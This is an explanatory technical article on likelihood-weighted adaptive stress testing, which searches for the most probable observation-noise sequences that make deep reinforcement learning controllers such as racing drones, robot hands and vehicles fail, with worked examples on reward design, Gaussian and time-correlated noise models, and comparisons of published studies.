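# Likelihood-weighted stress testing of deep reinforcement learning policies through observation noise

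## What is being tested, and why add noise to what the agent observes?

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to control something, such as a drone, a robot hand or a simulated car. The trained network, called the controller here, acts on measurements that contain errors. Likelihood-weighted stress testing through observation noise is a family of methods for finding plausible errors that would make the controller fail. A search program runs the controller in a simulator, adds an error to its input at every time step, and looks for the most probable sequence of errors that ends in a crash or a fall. The main method of this kind is adaptive stress testing, which treats choosing the errors as a separate decision problem.

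The aim is to find rare failures. Even a drone controller that succeeds in 9,999 of 10,000 simulated flights would lose a drone about every ten days in a fleet making a thousand flights a day.

### Policies and their training

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, a model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) defines it with five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

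A policy is the function that picks the agent's actions. An episode is one run, from a starting state until the agent reaches a terminal state, such as a crash, or time runs out. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network as the policy and adjusts the network's weights over many episodes, so that actions followed by high total reward become more likely. Roboticists mostly do this in simulation, where a crash does no damage. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) cites scale and safety as the reasons, but adds that a policy can score well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies.

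One example is Swift, the drone that Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues built and raced against three human champions in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023). Its policy is a small network with two layers of 128 nodes. The policy takes 31 numbers as input: an estimate of the drone's position, velocity and orientation, the relative position of the next gate's corners, and the previous action. It outputs four numbers, the desired thrust and rotation rates. During training, the policy is rewarded for progress towards the next gate, keeping the camera pointed at it and giving smooth commands, and is penalised for crashing. Training ran for 100 million simulated steps, in episodes of 1,500, and took 50 minutes on one workstation.

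### The true state and what the policy receives

The exact state is available in a simulator, but a policy on a real drone has to work from an observation, which may be incomplete or wrong. Swift estimates its motion from camera images and an inertial sensor. At racing speed the images blur and the estimate drifts, so a separate network detects the corners of the gates, and a Kalman filter (a standard algorithm for merging a running prediction with new measurements) uses those corners to correct the drift. The policy acts on the corrected estimate.

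Errors enter this chain at different points, and where they enter matters for testing. Sensor noise is error in the raw measurement, such as a blurred image or a gate corner placed a few pixels off. State-estimate error is the difference between the true state and the estimate that the filter or perception system passes to the policy. A good filter removes much of the sensor noise, but it can also turn a momentary sensor fault into an estimate error that lasts many steps.

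Here, observation noise means an error added to what the policy observes, while the true state of the world stays the same. If a filter processes the observations first, the tester can add the error before the filter, which tests the filter and the policy together, or after it, which tests only the policy. The "system under test" is whatever receives the noisy input, meaning the policy plus any filter or planner that runs with it.

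Such errors affect some controllers much more than others. Kaufmann and colleagues measured the errors in Swift's motion estimates by comparing estimates from three real flights, about 50 seconds in all, with data from an external motion-capture system. They then introduced similar errors in simulation. A racing policy trained on exact states could not complete a single lap with these errors, and neither could a policy trained with randomized observations and dynamics or a conventional controller following a precomputed optimal path. Swift's policy completed the track after further training on the measured errors.

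Performance fell less in the navigation tests in *NavRL++* (2026) than in drone racing. For a policy trained in a clean simulation, outright perception failure cut the success rate by more than 5%, while input noise, delay and control disturbance each cut it by roughly 1–3%. A racing drone flies at its physical limits and close to the gates, which probably explains some of the difference. Walking robots may be more like the drone. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), estimation errors and delays upset the timing of the gait, and policies trained on perfect state information become brittle.

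These results all describe typical errors. A 1–3% drop in success under random noise does not show which errors caused the drop, or whether some ordinary sequence of errors would make the policy fail every time.

### The noisy closed loop

With observation noise, one step of an episode looks like this:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), policy(s(t) + noise(t)))

Here s(t) is the true state at time t, and f is the simulator's rule for producing the next state (leaving out any other randomness). The simulator applies f to the exact state, while the policy receives the state with noise added. The noise affects the next state only by changing the policy's action, so it does not directly move the drone or the gate.

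So an error that leaves the action unchanged has no effect, however large it is, while a tiny error can matter a lot if the policy is close to switching from braking to accelerating. The formula also separates observation noise from disturbances such as gusts of wind or reckless drivers, which act on the world directly. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment, causing a collision that no controller could have avoided. If the policy succeeds from a given start without noise but fails from the same start with it, the failure is caused by how the controller responds to wrong inputs.

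The loop is also the reason why testing one input at a time is not enough. Take a toy controller, a hand-written rule with no network in it, that should keep a vehicle at position 0. At every step it moves the vehicle back by a tenth of the observed offset:

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.1 × (x(t) + noise(t))

A single error of 30 cm displaces the vehicle by 3 cm, and the following steps correct it. Errors of 30 cm that alternate in sign never push it more than 3 cm off. Twenty errors of 30 cm in the same direction leave it 26 cm off. If the lane has a margin of 20 cm, only the last sequence is a failure, even though every error in all three is the same size and causes the same 3 cm of wrong movement. Checking each input separately would therefore find only harmless mistakes. If a neural network replaces the rule, the response to a given error changes from state to state, and nobody can work out the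 dangerous sequence from a formula.

Something similar happens with a real policy. Pei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand*, trained policies in simulation to fit two objects together within a single robot hand, with random position errors of 1 cm standard deviation on each axis. When they tested the policies with zero-mean noise, which scatters around the true position, performance stayed above 60% even at a standard deviation of 3 cm. Adding a constant offset for the whole episode was worse on one task, inserting a syringe plunger. With larger offsets, the policy did worse than one that received no estimate of the objects at all. The two tests aren't perfectly comparable, because the offset was added to the ordinary noise and so increased the total error. These policies do have memory, however, so they can in principle average out scattered errors but not a constant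 one.

The same problem arises in work on training. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) criticizes many existing methods for aiming at robustness state by state without explicitly accounting for the cumulative effect of perturbations along a trajectory. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) includes a related fault on the output side, in which an actuator increasingly repeats an old action instead of carrying out the policy's new one. The path also departs from the clean run in this case because the wrong action is applied repeatedly.

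Sequences are much harder to search than single inputs. Kaufmann and colleagues modelled Swift's estimate errors in nine dimensions, covering position, velocity and orientation. A tester who wanted to control the errors completely over an episode of 1,500 steps would have to choose 13,500 numbers.

### Failures, and the cost of waiting for one

Before searching for failures, a tester has to define them. The simplest way is to choose a set of states, called the failure set, and count an episode as a failure if the true state ever enters it. For a simulated humanoid, the set might contain every state in which the body has fallen over. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart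 vertically at the same moment. Missing a deadline can also be a failure if the state includes a clock. Only the true state counts, so a drone that hits a gate has failed even if its own estimate placed it in clear air.

The methods covered here assume black-box access, meaning that the tester can run the system, feed it inputs and observe its outputs, but does not use the network's weights or the program's code. Corso and colleagues apply the term to any system whose inner model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. Mathematicians can prove properties of small networks by analysing the weights, but networks with millions or billions of weights are generally too large for this. Black-box testing scales to these networks, and it also works when a manufacturer supplies only a compiled program. However, a black-box search can find a failure but generally cannot prove that none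 exists.

The obvious black-box method is Monte Carlo testing. The tester draws the errors for every step at random from a noise model (a probability distribution over errors), runs many episodes this way, and counts the failures. This is simple and gives a direct, unbiased estimate of the failure rate, but it is slow when failures are rare. If each episode fails independently with probability p, the first failure takes 1/p episodes on average. The chance of seeing no failure in N episodes is (1 − p)^N, so a tester who wants a 95% chance of at least one failure needs about 3/p episodes.

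In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid trained by deep reinforcement learning. It fell about once in 150,000 episodes, and random testing needed 77 hours to find one fall. By the formula above, even a test of 300,000 episodes, more than were used in training, would have had about a 14% chance of finding no falls. Developers usually test for much less time than they train, so they could easily have concluded that the humanoid did not fall.

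More recently, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, ran a commercial truck-driving system through 2,000 random episodes in which another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck and noise distorted its perceived position. The runs took just over 26 hours and produced no collision. With 95% confidence, 2,000 episodes without a collision rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 670. At 47 seconds per episode, a failure with a probability of one in a million would take about a year and a half to appear, on average.

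How serious this is depends on the simulator. Swift's training ran the equivalent of about 67,000 full episodes in 50 minutes. At that rate, an event as rare as the humanoid's fall would turn up in about two hours. Random episodes are also easy to spread over many machines. For a fast simulator and a moderately rare failure, Monte Carlo testing may be enough. The case for a directed search is strongest when episodes are slow to run, or when the failures that matter are much rarer than one in a hundred thousand.

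### Three features, and many studies with two

Three features define the subject: the tester adds errors to the observations, the system under test contains a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning, and the search scores each sequence of errors by its likelihood. Few published studies have all three features, and it is easy to assume wrongly that the many studies with two also have the third.

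| Study | Errors in observations | Tested policy trained by deep reinforcement learning | Search scored by likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner and colleagues | Yes | No: a commercial planner built on rules and optimization | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues | Possible: the method accepts any random disturbance | No: aircraft collision-avoidance software | Yes |
| Uesato and colleagues | No: the search varies starting conditions | Yes | Only in part: candidates are random draws from the normal starting conditions |
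| Kaufmann and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No: random draws from a measured error model |
| Pei and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No: fixed kinds and sizes of error |
| *NavRL++* | Yes | Yes | No: separate tests of each disturbance |

The trucking study is the easiest to misread because Warner and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the agent that chose the errors, but not the planner that received them. Their results are good evidence about searching for likely failures under observation noise, but much weaker evidence about how a trained neural network fails, since a planner with explicit rules and safety overrides may fail in quite different ways.

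## How is a likely failure defined and scored?

Adaptive stress testing began in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace an older system called TCAS. ACAS X warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. Near mid-air collisions were already extremely rare, and the developers needed to know how the remaining ones could happen. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) proposed using reinforcement learning to search for the most probable path to a near mid-air collision. The tester only needs to be able to restart the simulator, step it forward, check for a collision and control its random numbers.

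The later journal article by Lee and colleagues gives the fullest account. They received an ACAS X prototype as a compiled program whose internal state they could not see. Their searcher (the algorithm that chooses the disturbances) controlled how the simulated pilots flew, and a statistical model learned from national radar data estimated the probability of each manoeuvre. The searcher found a near mid-air collision from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 with three. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none.

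In one group of three-aircraft failures, each plane received conflicting messages from the other two about who should climb. All three then got the same instruction and closed in on each other without gaining any vertical separation. The ACAS X team already knew of this flaw, which is some evidence that the search finds real problems. Other failures needed a pilot to swerve violently towards the other plane at the last moment. Lee and colleagues considered these even rarer than their model predicted, partly because the simulator left out the early traffic alerts that pilots get. The ranking of failures therefore depends on how accurate the probability model is.

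The sensors in these tests had no noise, so the ACAS X study has only one of the three features, the likelihood scoring. But the scoring works the same way if the searcher chooses sensor errors instead of manoeuvres.

### The constrained problem

Corso and colleagues distinguish falsification, which looks for any failure, from the search for the most likely failure. With observation noise, falsification is often too easy. A Gaussian noise model allows errors of any size, so the search can place a car's observed position ten metres left of its true position. An error that large will usually make a lane-keeping policy crash, but an engineer learns very little from the result.

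Likelihood scoring instead ranks the failures by how probable their errors are. Errors are continuous quantities, so the noise model gives each one a probability density, written p. The chance that an error falls in a small interval is roughly the density times the width of the interval. If the errors at different steps are independent, the density of a noise sequence (all the errors of one episode) is the product of the densities at each step. The problem is then:

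maximize p(noise(0)) × p(noise(1)) × … × p(noise(T−1))

subject to the true state at step T being in the failure set

T is the step at which the episode ends. A given noise sequence must always produce the same episode, so the searcher must control any other randomness in the policy, the filter or the simulator. Lee and colleagues let p depend on the current state, which would allow, say, larger camera errors in the dark. But they assume that an error does not depend on earlier errors. That is a strong assumption for real sensors, and part of the larger problem of choosing a plausible noise model.

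The score also leaves out the probability of the starting state. Lee and colleagues drew a starting state at random and then held it fixed, so a sequence could score well even if its starting state almost never occurs. They note this problem with one of the failures they found, where it was unclear how the aircraft could have reached their initial positions.

### A reward for every step

The problem above scores a whole sequence at once, while a reinforcement learning searcher works with a reward at each step. Taking the logarithm turns the product of the steps' densities into a sum, so each step can contribute its own log density to the reward. Because a larger product always has a larger logarithm, the sequence with the highest sum of log densities also has the highest density.

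Logarithms also keep the numbers within a range that computers can handle. Swift, the racing drone, would need 13,500 error values in a full-length episode. Even if every error were zero, the density under unit Gaussian noise would be about 10^−5388, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The logarithm of that density is about −12,400, which a computer can store easily.

With this change, the usual reward has three cases:

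- log p(noise(t)) at each step while the episode is running
- a constant, either zero or a positive bonus, if the episode ends in failure
- −α − β × distance if the episode ends safely, where "distance" measures how close the system came to failing

Every failing episode gets the same constant, so failures are ranked only by their log densities. The penalty also applies to safe episodes. Lee and colleagues add a bonus for failure and subtract the miss distance for safe episodes, with no separate α. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, set the reward for failure to zero and make α large. One of their examples tests a neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning to balance a pole on a cart, with α = 10,000 and β = 1,000. The searcher pushes the cart and doesn't change the observations, so the example has two of the three features.

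The formulation has changed little since. Warner and colleagues used it in 2026 for their trucking tests, with the smallest distance to the other vehicle as the distance term. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) restates it for ships.

How a program treats the final error can change which failure scores highest. If it gives the failure reward in place of the log density for the step that causes the failure, the error at that step isn't penalized, and the best strategy is to wait and then add one very large error at the end. Lee and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by counting the error's log density first and adding the failure reward afterwards.

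The discount factor also affects the score. Lee and colleagues set it to 1, so every step counts equally. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, trained a searcher on 50-step episodes with a discount factor of 0.99. That setting penalizes an error at the last step only 61% as much as the same error at the first, which makes late errors look more likely than they are.

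### Gaussian noise and the Mahalanobis distance

For Gaussian noise, the log density has a simple form. If a single error has mean zero and standard deviation σ, then:

log p(noise) = −½ × (noise/σ)² − log(σ√(2π))

The second term is the same for every error. Without it, the penalty is 0.5 for an error of one standard deviation, 2 for two standard deviations and 50 for ten. These penalties are in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. One extra nat makes a sequence about 2.7 times less likely, and 2.3 extra nats make it about ten times less likely.

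An observation usually has several components, such as position and velocity, and their errors may be correlated. The Mahalanobis distance extends "number of standard deviations from the mean" to this case. For an error vector n, a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ (which lists how much each component varies and how the components vary together), the distance is:

M(n) = √((n − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (n − μ))

The log density is then −½M² plus a constant. If the components are independent, M² is the sum of the squared errors, where each error is divided by its standard deviation before squaring.

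Correlation between errors can change the likelihood penalty, M²/2, a lot. Suppose the position and velocity errors are both two standard deviations in size. If they are independent, M² is 8 and the penalty is 4 nats. If they have a correlation of 0.8 and both errors are positive, the penalty falls to 2.2 nats, because such errors usually occur together. If one is positive and the other negative, it rises to 20 nats.

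### A worked example

Take the toy vehicle again, which moves back by a tenth of its observed offset at every step. Its rule can be rewritten as:

x(t+1) = 0.9 × x(t) − 0.1 × noise(t)

The vehicle starts at 0, and the episode runs for 10 steps. The noise at each step is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The episode is a failure if the vehicle is at least 1 unit from the centre after the last step.

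Each error moves the vehicle by a tenth of its size, and each later step shrinks that displacement by 10%. After 10 steps:

x(10) = −0.1 × (noise(9) + 0.9 × noise(8) + 0.9² × noise(7) + … + 0.9⁹ × noise(0))

The last error has its full effect on the final position, while only 39% of the first one's effect is left. The searcher has to make the sum in brackets reach 10 in size, at the lowest total of ½ × noise². The cost of an error grows with its square, so it is cheaper to spread the work over all the steps than to do it in one. But late errors achieve more for the same cost. The best compromise makes every error proportional to its remaining effect:

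noise(t) = c × 0.9^(9−t)

The squared weights, from 1 down to 0.9¹⁸, add up to 4.623. To reach 10, c must be 10/4.623 = 2.163. The errors therefore rise from 0.84 standard deviations at the first step to 2.16 at the last, all with the same sign. Together they lower the log-likelihood by ½ × 10²/4.623 = 10.8 nats relative to zero error. Reversing every sign gives an equally likely sequence that ends on the other side of the centre.

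| Failing sequence | Size of each error, in standard deviations | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Rising errors, same sign (the likeliest) | 0.84 to 2.16 | 10.8 |
| Constant error | 1.54 | 11.8 |
| One error at the last step | 10 | 50 |
| One error at the first step | 25.8 | 333 |
| Errors of equal size and alternating sign | 29.2 | 4,255 |

The most likely sequence has a density about 10¹⁷ times that of a single error at the last step. No error in it is unusual on its own, since a Gaussian error exceeds 2.16 standard deviations in either direction about 3% of the time. The sequence is rare because ten errors in a row all point the same way and grow.

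With positive errors, the vehicle drifts to the negative side of the centre, but throughout the episode the controller observes it on the positive side. Before the last step, the vehicle is at −0.87, and the controller observes it at +1.29 and steers it further out. The errors have to grow because they must cancel the real offset before they can create a false one.

A constant error has a log-likelihood only one nat below that of the best sequence, so the exact shape of the error hardly matters here. Persistence matters much more because, when a loop accumulates errors, likelihood scoring favours small errors that keep pushing in the same direction. A tester who checked only for large sensor faults would miss these errors.

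When the effect of past errors fades quickly, spreading the error over several steps makes a failure only slightly more likely. If the vehicle corrected 90% of its observed offset at each step instead of 10%, the likeliest failure would have an error of 1.1 standard deviations at the last step, 0.11 at the step before, and even smaller errors earlier. These errors would reduce the log-likelihood by 0.61 nats, compared with 0.62 for a single error at the last step. This stronger controller also fails far more easily, because it passes most of each error directly to the vehicle's position.

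These costs rank individual sequences. They do not give the probability that the vehicle fails, which depends on all the failing sequences together.

### How large should the penalty be?

The constrained problem rules out safe episodes. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, build this into the reward by giving safe episodes minus infinity. This matches the constraint exactly, but a near miss scores the same as an uneventful trip, so the search is no better than guessing until it finds its first failure.

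A finite penalty with a distance term gives the searcher something to improve from the start. In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino call this a softened version of the original problem because a penalty replaces the constraint. A safe episode can therefore in principle get the best score.

For the toy vehicle, suppose that α is 0 and β is 10, so that a safe episode loses 10 points for every unit by which the vehicle falls short of the failure line. (These scores omit the constant part of the log density, so an episode without noise loses no points for its errors.) The most likely failure scores −10.8. An episode without noise ends at 0 and scores −10, which is already better. The best episode ends at 0.46, less than halfway to failure, and scores −7.7. A searcher that found the highest-scoring episode would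 therefore return a safe one.

The best-scoring episode will be a failure if α exceeds the cost of the likeliest failure, which is 10.8 here. The distance term alone is also enough if β is at least 21.6. Published penalties are much larger because the tester doesn't know the cost of the likeliest failure before the search. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a simulated car at a pedestrian crossing with a penalty of 10,000 plus 1,000 times the distance between car and pedestrian. Koren and Kochenderfer used values ten times as large on a similar crossing. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, explain that very large values are meant to make the searcher find a failure first and only then make it more likely.

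No finite penalty puts every failure above every safe episode, since a Gaussian error can be arbitrarily large and lower a failure's score by any amount. This doesn't matter as long as the likeliest failure has the highest score. Lee and colleagues' proof that their reward solves the constrained problem depends on the same condition. Its last step turns the sum of log densities into a product but leaves the bonus and the penalty unchanged, which in general gives a different objective. The two objectives have the same best sequence only if the gap between bonus and penalty is large enough, a condition that Lee and colleagues do state.

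A penalty can also be too large in practice. Reinforcement learning agents choose partly at random while they train, and they maximize the average reward. Suppose that α is 10,000 and 1% of a searcher's episodes end safely. These misses lower its average reward per episode by 100 points, about nine times as much as all the errors in the most likely failure subtract. The searcher can raise its average by making the errors larger than necessary so that it almost never misses, but its typical failure will then be less likely than the most likely one. Lee and colleagues' algorithm reduces this problem by keeping the best single episode of the whole search.

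Another weakness of the distance term is that it only helps if reducing the distance leads towards a failure. For collisions, the gap between the two vehicles is a natural choice. For other requirements, Corso and colleagues describe "robustness", a number computed from a formal statement of the requirement. It is large when the system meets the requirement comfortably, small when the system barely meets it, and negative when the system violates it.

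Lipkis and Agogino also describe a version that gives the guidance at every step, rewarding the searcher in proportion to how much the distance shrinks. Over an episode, the sum of these rewards is proportional to the starting distance minus the final distance. Every failure ends at distance zero, so all failures from the same start receive the same total from these rewards, and their ranking doesn't change.

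### When the score is not a density

Some studies replace the log density with a simpler function of the Mahalanobis distance M, which can reverse the ranking of failures. Koren and Kochenderfer subtract M at each step, where Gaussian noise would require ½M². In the toy example, the total penalty is then 14.1 for the rising sequence and 10 for the single error at the last step, so the single error scores better. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues subtract log(1 + M), which gives the single error an even larger advantage, with a penalty of 2.4 against 8.6 for the rising sequence.

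This is because the scores penalize large errors differently. With the square, one error of ten standard deviations gets ten times the total penalty of ten errors of one. With M, the penalties are equal, and with log(1 + M), the single large error gets the smaller penalty. Choosing a score therefore amounts to choosing a noise model. In one dimension, subtracting M is the correct score for Laplace noise, which produces large errors much more often than Gaussian noise does. That may suit a sensor that is usually accurate but occasionally far off. Using log(1 + M) is harder to defend, because no probability distribution over unlimited errors falls off so slowly.

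Koren, Alsaif and colleagues tested a rule-based driver, not a trained policy, at a pedestrian crossing. They compared two searchers, one based on tree search and one on deep reinforcement learning. Each searcher controlled how the pedestrians walked and the noise added to each pedestrian's measured position and velocity. In the first scenario, the tree search's best collision scored −131, of which 60 points came from sensor noise. The deep reinforcement learning searcher's best collision scored −62, with noise close to zero most of the time.

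Koren, Alsaif and colleagues conclude that the noise should be sparse. Noise that contributes nothing to a collision should be zero under any of these scores. But log(1 + M) also discourages small persistent errors that do contribute, so the study is only weak evidence that persistent sensor errors were unimportant at this crossing.

### Episodes of different lengths

Densities can rank two failures of the same length under the same noise model, but comparing raw densities between failures of different lengths can be misleading because their units differ. A probability has no units, but the density of an error in metres has the unit "per metre". The density of a 10-step sequence of such errors is therefore in units of metres to the power −10, and that of a 20-step sequence is in metres to the power −20.

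If the toy vehicle has 20 steps instead of 10, its most likely failure needs slightly smaller errors, which lower the log density by 9.6 nats instead of 10.8. But the constant part of the log density, which is −0.92 per step for unit noise, is added 20 times instead of 10. The full log densities are −28.0 for the longer sequence and −20.0 for the shorter one, so the shorter one looks about 3,000 times more likely. If one unit is 10 cm and the same errors are written in metres, the standard deviation becomes 0.1 and the constant becomes +1.38 per step. The log densities are then +18.0 for the longer sequence and +3.0 for the shorter one, so the longer one looks over three million times more likely, although only the unit has changed.

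The choice of units can affect the search. If the constant is negative, the searcher gains by causing a failure early and ending the episode. A positive constant adds reward at every step, so the searcher gains by delaying the failure.

The usual remedy is to give all sequences the same length. Lipkis and Agogino treat failure as a state that the system cannot leave, so a failure at step 10 of a 20-step test still counts as one at step 20. Errors after the failure have no effect, so their most likely value is zero. For Gaussian noise with the same spread at every step, this gives the same ranking as leaving out the constant and comparing the sums of ½M². By that measure, the longer toy sequence is more likely by 1.2 nats, whatever units the errors are measured in.

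Published densities need the same care. Lee and colleagues report one two-aircraft failure after 36 seconds with a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ and another after 48 seconds with 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The second density is about 12 times higher, but this ratio depends on the units of measurement, because the simulator moves in one-second steps and the second density has 12 more factors. Measuring one of the continuous variables in units half the size would divide the ratio by 2¹², or about 4,000, and reverse the order. Another of their failures has a density of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, which does not mean that it happens once in 3,700 encounters. Lee and colleagues describe such manoeuvres as very rare in operation. Lipkis and Agogino warn about the opposite mistake of reading a tiny density as a sign that a system is exceptionally safe.

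The correction does not always change the order of the scores. Julian and colleagues searched for image errors that would steer a simulated aircraft off a taxiway. The aircraft's neural network had learned from labelled images rather than by reinforcement learning, so this study has two of the three features, observation noise and likelihood scoring. One failure took 11 steps and had a log-likelihood of −98. Another took 46 steps and had −250, although its errors were smaller on average. The published figures are consistent with subtracting a constant 0.92 at each step. Without that constant, the scores are −88 and −207. The longer failure is still much less likely because 46 errors of nearly three standard deviations are together less likely than 11 errors of four.

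That 46-step sequence was not the likeliest failure available, either. A simpler search, limited to the two extreme error levels, had found a 21-step failure from the same start, with a log-likelihood of −148. The search that returned the 46-step sequence could also have found this failure, because its six error levels included those two extremes. The constrained problem has an exact answer, but a search returns only the likeliest failure it has found.

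## What counts as plausible noise?

The noise model determines how likely each failure is, so any error in it carries over to a search for the most likely failure. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) shows that the noise model also affects the failure distribution (the noise model restricted to the sequences that end in failure) and the total probability of failure. Designers typically build the noise model from real-world data or expert knowledge, and they can choose from several kinds.

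### The main choices

The simplest model draws a fresh Gaussian error at every step, with the same spread everywhere. The toy vehicle had noise of this kind. The model needs only one number per component, but few real sensors behave this way.

Errors in perceived position usually grow with range. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that a distant object covers fewer camera pixels and returns fewer laser points. For their trucking tests, Warner and colleagues gave the perceived position of the nearest vehicle a zero-mean Gaussian error with these standard deviations:

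lengthwise: 0.02x + 1

sideways: 0.00625y + 0.2

Here x and y are the lengthwise and sideways distances to that vehicle. If they are in metres, the lengthwise standard deviation is 1.2 m at a distance of 10 m and 2 m at 50 m. A 3 m lengthwise error then lowers the log-likelihood by 3.1 nats at 10 m but only 1.1 nats at 50 m, so the search favours errors made while the other vehicle is far away.

A varying spread also lets the searcher raise its score by keeping the vehicles close together, whatever errors it adds. At each step, the part of the log density that doesn't depend on the error is about 0.5 nats higher at 10 m than at 50 m. Measuring the errors in standard deviations instead of metres removes this effect.

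A constant bias is an error that stays the same for the whole episode, so the tester models it with a single offset drawn at the start. Pei and colleagues name misaligned coordinate frames and mistakes in estimating a camera's parameters as plausible causes. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists bounded bias among three common classes of perception error in driving, alongside measurement noise and random jumps.

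Many real errors lie between these extremes, because they drift slowly. Engineers often describe them with a Gauss-Markov process. García Crespillo, Joerger and Langel (2020), in *Tight Bounds for Uncertain Time-Correlated Errors with Gauss-Markov Structure*, give a version for discrete time steps, which in its simplest form is:

noise(t) = a × noise(t−1) + σ√(1 − a²) × w(t)

Each w(t) is a fresh draw from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The number a equals exp(−Δt/τ), where Δt is the step length and τ is the time constant, which sets how long errors last. The square root keeps the overall standard deviation at σ for every a. Setting a to 0 gives independent noise, and as a approaches 1 the error becomes a constant bias.

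Dunik and Orejas (2024) report in *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring* that models of satellite navigation often use a time constant of about 100 seconds. With one reading per second, a is 0.99, so the error changes little during a 15-second episode. Adaptive stress testing can handle such noise without a new scoring rule, because the searcher chooses the independent draws w(t) and the simulator stores the previous error as part of its state.

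In a dropout, the sensor reports nothing. Piazzoni and colleagues model dropouts with a chain that switches at random between two states, "detected" and "missed", so they can set how often the sensor misses an object separately from how long each gap lasts. Suppose a camera misses 10% of frames. The chance that it misses a given run of ten frames is one in ten billion if the misses are independent, but about 4% if the average gap lasts ten frames.

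The difference mattered when Piazzoni and colleagues tested Apollo, an open-source driving system whose planner was not a deep reinforcement learning policy. In a car-following test, raising the detection rate above about 75% did not help, while the length of the gaps in detection had a much stronger effect. In another test, where a pedestrian crossed the road, frequent short gaps were dangerous. The software kept losing track of the pedestrian, so it could not estimate a walking speed and did not brake. Position errors with a standard deviation of up to 12% of the distance barely changed safety.

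Filtering changes the error again. A Kalman filter predicts the next state from a model of the system's motion, then moves that prediction part of the way towards the new measurement. It moves the prediction further when the measurement is more reliable. Each prediction starts from the filter's last estimate, so part of every past error remains in the new estimate.

Suppose a filter predicts the motion perfectly, then always moves its estimate 20% of the way from the prediction to the measurement. Its new error is 80% of its old error plus 20% of the new sensor error. The filter cuts the standard deviation of independent sensor noise to a third, but the resulting errors have a correlation of 0.8 between one step and the next. A constant sensor bias eventually appears in the estimate at full size.

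Independent noise added after a filter therefore poorly imitates what the filter produces. The tester can instead add noise to the raw measurements or use time-correlated noise after the filter. Dunik and Orejas point out that the time constant depends on every sensor the filter combines, so the right value may be hard to find.

### Ten coincidences or one event

The toy vehicle fails after ten steps if every error is 1.54 standard deviations in the same direction. A Gaussian error is at least that large in a given direction about 6% of the time. The probability of ten such errors in a row is about one in a trillion if the errors are independent, but still about 6% under a constant-bias model, because a single draw sets all ten errors.

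The table compares four noise models for this vehicle. The likelihood penalties are in nats, relative to zero error under the same model. The last column gives the probability that the vehicle ends at least 1 unit from the centre.

| Noise model | Rising errors (0.84 to 2.16) | Constant error (1.54) | One error of 10 at the last step | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian | 10.8 | 11.8 | 50 | 1 in 300,000 |
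| Time-correlated Gaussian, a = 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 263 | 7% |
| Constant Gaussian bias | Impossible | 1.2 | Impossible | 12% |
| Independent, but 1% of readings have ten times the spread | 10.8 | 11.8 | 7.4 | 1.5% |

In the first three models, each individual error has the same distribution, a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, so an engineer who pooled the errors from many episodes and ignored their order could not tell the models apart. Yet the chance of failure varies across these models by a factor of almost 40,000, and the constant error becomes more likely than the rising one once errors persist. Occasional faulty readings make the single large error the most likely of the three.

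Correlation can also reduce risk. Dunik and Orejas calculated how often a navigation monitor raises a false alarm because its error crosses a threshold. With a time constant of 100 seconds, the chance of a false alarm at the hundredth sample, given none before, was about a sixth of what it would be if errors were independent. Consecutive errors are similar, so an error below the threshold will probably still be below it at the next sample. A policy that fails only after one very large error likewise gets fewer separate chances to fail. Independent noise can therefore overstate the risk for such a policy, although it understates the risk for policies that accumulate errors.

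Experiments on persistent noise need to keep the amount of noise fixed. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training deep reinforcement learning agents with time-correlated observation noise. The score of a simulated running robot fell from 8,920 to −42, and that of a pole-balancing agent fell from 500 to 53. But the more correlated noise also had a higher variance, so part of the drop may come from larger errors. The study has two of the three features, lacking only a search scored by likelihood.

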